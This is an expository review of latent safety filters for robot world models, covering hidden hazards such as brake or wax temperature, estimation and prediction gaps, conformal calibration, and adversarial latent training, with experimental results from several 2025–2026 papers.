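Suppose the delivery cart's latent state z contains its position and speed but not the temperature of its brakes, which work badly when hot. Two carts with the same position and speed then have the same z, and so the same safety value, even if one has hot brakes and the other cool. An adversary that perturbs z cannot distinguish them either, so it can only lower the value for both.

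Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) work out in *Latent Safety Filters* when a lower value is enough. Let h(x) be the true safety margin in physical state x. Among all reachable states that share the same z, let D(z) be the largest drop in h below its value in a chosen reference state. If a latent safety value φ(z) is no higher than h in the reference state, then

h(x) ≥ φ(z) − D(z).

If the brakes settle at some temperature, D is finite, and the cart can stay safe by keeping a larger margin. If they keep heating up and the stopping distance grows without limit, D is infinite and no margin is enough.

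In one example, a simulated cart balances a pole on a track that extends 2 m to either side. The encoder's latent state, z, includes the pole's angle and angular velocity but not the cart's position and speed. Two runs started with the same pole angle but different hidden cart states. Their latent states were identical throughout, yet one cart ran off the track after 1.8 seconds and the other ran off the opposite end after 9 seconds. A model can predict z perfectly here, so a monitor that looks for prediction errors would not detect the hazard.

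Accurate prediction is therefore poor evidence that z contains the hazard. Mootz and colleagues also trained 30 encoders in the ordinary way and 30 with an extra requirement that the cart's position be recoverable from z. The requirement cut the median estimate of D from 0.80 to 0.03. The better encoders couldn't be identified by their prediction error, which was larger on average. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) also distinguishes useful visual prediction from reliable evaluation of constraints.

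### Heating wax

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) studied this problem on a real robot arm in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* The arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate, and the wax was not allowed to exceed 72 °C. A color camera shows when part of the wax has melted, but not the wax's temperature. An infrared camera shows the temperature directly.

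They trained one world model on color images and another on color and infrared images, using 180 recorded runs in which a person moved the pan up and down. Each model got its own safety filter. The task policy left the pan on the hotplate, so the filter had to lift it in time. In 20 trials each, the filter with infrared lifted the pan every time, while the color-only filter failed in 17. Because there were so few trials, the 95 percent confidence interval for the infrared filter's success rate has a lower bound of 80 percent.

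The color-camera filter often intervened before the wax overheated, but the backup policy it switched to usually left the pan where it was, because the model had not learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating. In one recorded run, the model predicted a failure even while the arm was lifting the pan.

In one simulation, a vehicle starts on a hot disk and must leave before it overheats, but burns become visible in the color image only after it has left. The filter trained with infrared drove the vehicle off the disk, while the one trained on color images alone made it stop there, so it overheated without the burns ever becoming visible. If temperature were part of the state, staying on the disk would have a low safety value whether or not the damage was visible.

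Kim and colleagues call this an estimation gap, meaning that the observations do not reveal whether the robot is violating the constraint now.

### Pouring rice

In a prediction gap, the robot can see a failure once it happens but can't reliably predict it. To study this, Kim and colleagues had the arm tilt an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera showed spilled rice but not the bottle's contents. A touch sensor on the gripper provided information about them. Half of the 650 training runs used an empty bottle.

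They then ran 50 trials with a full bottle and a policy trained to spill it. Before each sequence of 16 actions, which lasts about a second, the world model predicted the probability of a spill. The camera-only model predicted a probability below 20 percent for over half of the sequences that caused a spill, while the model with touch did so for only one.

The missing sensor doesn't fully explain this optimism. Half of the training bottles were full, so a well-calibrated model without touch sensing should predict a spill probability near one half when the tilt is steep enough to empty a full bottle.

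### Measuring the gaps

To find estimation gaps before deployment, Kim and colleagues measure how much an observation X reveals about the safety label Y ("safe" or "unsafe"). The mutual information is

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

where the entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label and H(Y | X) is what remains of it after the observation. Dividing by H(Y) gives 0 if the observation reveals nothing and 1 if it settles the question.

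| Sensors | Wax | Rice |
|---|---|---|
| Color camera | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| Infrared (wax) or touch (rice) | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.97 |

For wax, a simple classifier based on the color images was right 87 percent of the time. Accuracy is misleading when failures are rare, so this result is not necessarily better than 0.22. If 10 percent of images are unsafe, a program that always answers "safe" is right 90 percent of the time, even though its answers give no information about which images are unsafe.

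The numbers are estimates of a lower bound because they depend on how well a simple classifier can predict the label from the encoder's output. A low number can therefore mean that the encoder or the classifier missed information that is in the image. The wax estimate is also based on little data, since only 4 of the 40 runs were set aside for evaluation.

The rice column shows that this measure cannot detect a prediction gap. The camera scores 0.96 because spilled rice is easy to see. Kim and colleagues therefore also compare the model's predictions 16 steps ahead with what happened. For rice, the overall score was 0.988 out of 1 for the model without touch and 0.991 for the model with it, so this test barely detected a problem that was obvious on the robot. The difference appeared only in cases where the two models disagreed, and the model with touch was right in about 75 percent of those.

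### What the remedies cost

For the wax experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a third world model to predict both color and infrared images from color images alone, so the robot needs no infrared camera after training. In the table, the infrared image's brightness represents temperature, and 0.75 corresponds to the 72 °C limit.

| Input to the filter | Pan lifted | Brightness when the filter intervened |
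|---|---|---|
| Color | 3 of 20 | 0.59 ± 0.30 |
| Color, with infrared in training | 20 of 20 | 0.52 ± 0.21 |
| Color and infrared | 20 of 20 | 0.70 ± 0.07 |

The new filter prevented overheating in every trial, but it intervened earlier and at less consistent temperatures than the filter with an infrared camera. Training with infrared apparently taught it the effect of lifting the pan, but not how to estimate the wax's current temperature. Its mutual information was only 0.15, no higher than before.

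In the rice-pouring experiment, they left the world model unchanged and used conformal prediction to set the threshold of predicted spill probability at which the robot stops pouring. They collected 50 runs that ended in a spill and sorted them by predicted probability. By the same ranking argument as for the cart's sensor errors, a threshold at the sixth-lowest value misses a new spill under the same conditions with probability at most 6/51, or about 12 percent.

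This threshold was 0.02 for the camera-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch. In 50 further trials with a full bottle, each controller spilled 7 times, close to the target. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the controller with touch poured in 30 of 50 trials and the camera-only controller in 9. The camera-only controller can't tell a full bottle from an empty one, so it avoids spills by rarely pouring from either.

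### Pessimism based on observed errors

Cao and Bansal responded in September 2026 with a filter that becomes more cautious when the world model makes mistakes. In *When World Models Lie*, they measure the model's error as the distance between each predicted latent state and the one the encoder infers from the next image. The filter draws a ball around the next prediction, with a radius based on recent errors, and uses the lowest safety value it can find inside the ball. The ball grows after an error larger than its radius and can shrink otherwise.

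The older filter UNISafe trains several networks and treats disagreement among them as a warning. In a simulated driving task, Cao and Bansal added a slippery zone that made the car 1.5 times faster than in training. With UNISafe, the car crashed because the networks agreed on the wrong prediction. The new filter steered the car away from the obstacle because the observed error rose immediately.

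They also tested four filters on a real arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a trash can. The arm replayed 120 recorded runs with each filter. Half of the recordings had originally succeeded and half had failed, divided equally among ordinary throws, sudden jerks and camera images that arrived 10 time steps late. With late images, the best of the other filters prevented 50 percent fewer failures than the new filter. With sudden jerks, UNISafe also prevented many failures.

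These problems all produce a mismatch between the images and the predictions, but an overheated pan that looks like a warm one does not. The ball would therefore stay small, and the filter would not intervene. Cao and Bansal say that their method is reactive and gives no formal safety guarantee.

### An adversary in the latent state

*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, October 2026) presents LUCID, a method that again uses an adversary. Its world model predicts a probability distribution over next latent states. The adversary replaces this distribution with a more harmful one inside a KL ball, and a safety policy trains against the adversary, much like the controller in ISAACS. A second limit penalizes latent states unlike any in the training data.

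The size of the ball matters a great deal. One experiment compared the learned safe set with the exact one on a simulated car with known disturbances.

| Radius of the KL ball | Unsafe states called safe | Safe states called unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Half the calibrated radius | 27% | 0.1% |
| Calibrated radius | 7% | 2% |
| Twice the calibrated radius | 0.7% | 73% |

In a simulated task where an arm slides one block onto another, LUCID reduced failures from 54 to 19 percent with one of the task policies. Without the second limit, the adversary produced physically impossible falls, and the filter became so cautious that the robot never completed the task.

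A real robot arm had to slide a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate without dropping it or turning it over. Seo and Bajcsy changed the friction by covering the spatula with different tapes, and the robot had no sensor to detect the change. They replayed 50 recorded runs on three surfaces and report a failure rate of 44 percent with an ordinary latent filter and 13 percent with LUCID. In another test, a large robot policy proposed eight action sequences at a time and the world model picked one. Considering LUCID's worst case for each sequence raised the success rate from 35 to 70 percent, with 20 trials per method.

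LUCID can guard against hidden friction because friction has visible effects. The training images include eggs that slid too far after the same motion, so the world model has learned that this can happen. The method should therefore help with prediction gaps, though it would make the robot more cautious. In the rice experiment, for example, the robot would presumably treat every bottle as full. LUCID helps much less with estimation gaps because, as Seo and Bajcsy note, the adversary can't produce outcomes that the world model never learned to represent.

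### Counting the safe actions that a filter refuses

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure how many safe actions a filter must refuse because of a poor latent state. They group logged actions that are similar and were taken in similar latent states. If a group contains nine safe actions and one hazardous one, a filter that makes a single decision for each group must refuse all ten to stop the hazard. The overlap is the share of all safe actions that are in such mixed groups, and the filter must refuse at least this share to stop every logged hazard.

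The experiments tested three filter designs in a simulated maze, where a ball has to avoid the walls and a block that appears only in the camera images. Each filter used a trained classifier, which can make finer distinctions than the groups. Conformal prediction was used to set the classifier's threshold so that the filter would accept at most 2 percent of hazardous actions.

| Latent state the filter uses | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
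|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world model's | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| The same, with safety labels in training | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| From a separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as without a filter, while wall collisions fell from 37 to 6 percent of episodes and block collisions from 11 to 1 percent. The other two latent states retained little information about the block, even though it was in the images. A separate encoder can recover information missing from the world model only if the sensors collected it.

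All three filters accepted about 2 percent of hazards overall, as intended. But the filter on the world model's latent state accepted 15 percent of the hazards caused by the block. Most hazards involved walls, and the filter accepted few enough of those to keep its overall rate at about 2 percent. An operator who saw only the overall rate would not notice the higher rate for the block.

### What the conformal guarantees cover

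Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) use conformal prediction for planning in *Pixels to Proofs*. They allow a δ/T chance of an error outside the calibrated set at each step, which keeps the chance over a plan of T steps below δ. A 5 percent limit over 20 steps allows 0.25 percent per step, which requires at least 399 calibration samples. In 35 simulated runs with this method, two robot arms moved a rope around an obstacle without touching it, while an ordinary latent safety filter avoided the obstacle in only 37 percent of runs.

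The methods limit different things over different periods:

| Method | What the guarantee limits | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Chance of accepting actions that cause a spill | One sequence, about a second |
| Mootz and colleagues | Chance of accepting a hazardous action | One action |
| Nath and colleagues | Chance that the latent state leaves the planned region | All steps of a plan |
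| Seo and Bajcsy | Chance that any prediction error exceeds the calibrated radius | A whole run |
| Cao and Bansal | Share of time steps with an error outside the ball | A whole run |

In the first two rows, the calibration uses real outcomes, such as spills. These guarantees hold even if the latent state omits the hazard, but the robot then refuses some safe actions. The guarantees also apply to each hazardous action separately. If a planner proposes ten hazardous actions in an episode, a 2 percent limit on the chance of accepting each one still allows up to a 20 percent chance of accepting at least one.

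The guarantees in the last two rows limit errors in the latent state, but a hidden hazard may not affect that state. Cao and Bansal's guarantee is also weak with the settings they used on the robot. For a 10-second run at 15 steps per second, it allows errors outside the ball at up to 56 percent of steps, and those steps could be the dangerous ones. There is also a 25 percent chance that the 56 percent limit fails.

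Conformal guarantees are also averages over possible calibration sets. With 50 calibration spills and a target of 12 percent, there is about a 5 percent chance that the threshold lets through more than 20 percent of future spills. All five guarantees assume that conditions stay like those during calibration, but the filter can change those conditions by intervening. Calibrating a threshold also does not correct errors in a learned value function. Agrawal and colleagues calibrate a threshold on how similar an image is to a failure, then apply it to the safety value, assuming that the value's errors are small.

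### Hidden states that nobody listed

Robust POMDPs can include states that no sensor measures, as long as the model lists them. Suppose an engineer includes the wax temperature and knows that the wax starts at 57 °C and warms by 0.1 to 0.2 °C per second. In the worst case, it reaches 72 °C after 75 seconds, so a controller with a clock can lift the pan before then without an infrared camera. This gives a real guarantee about temperature, but the controller is again overly cautious if the wax warms at the slower rate, because the wax will be at only 64.5 °C after 75 seconds.

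The color-camera model in the wax test could have learned such a clock, since it had a memory and its training included correct labels for overheating. But the filter's training started each predicted run from only five images, or less than two seconds of history. That may be one reason it did not learn to track the heating.

The tests for missing information also work only if someone has thought of the hazard. Kim and colleagues could measure the estimation gap only because they had labels from an infrared camera for the overheated wax, and measuring the overlap also requires actions labeled safe or hazardous. If the wax gave off harmful fumes that nobody measured, the infrared filter could still have the same perfect record and the same mutual information of 0.85.
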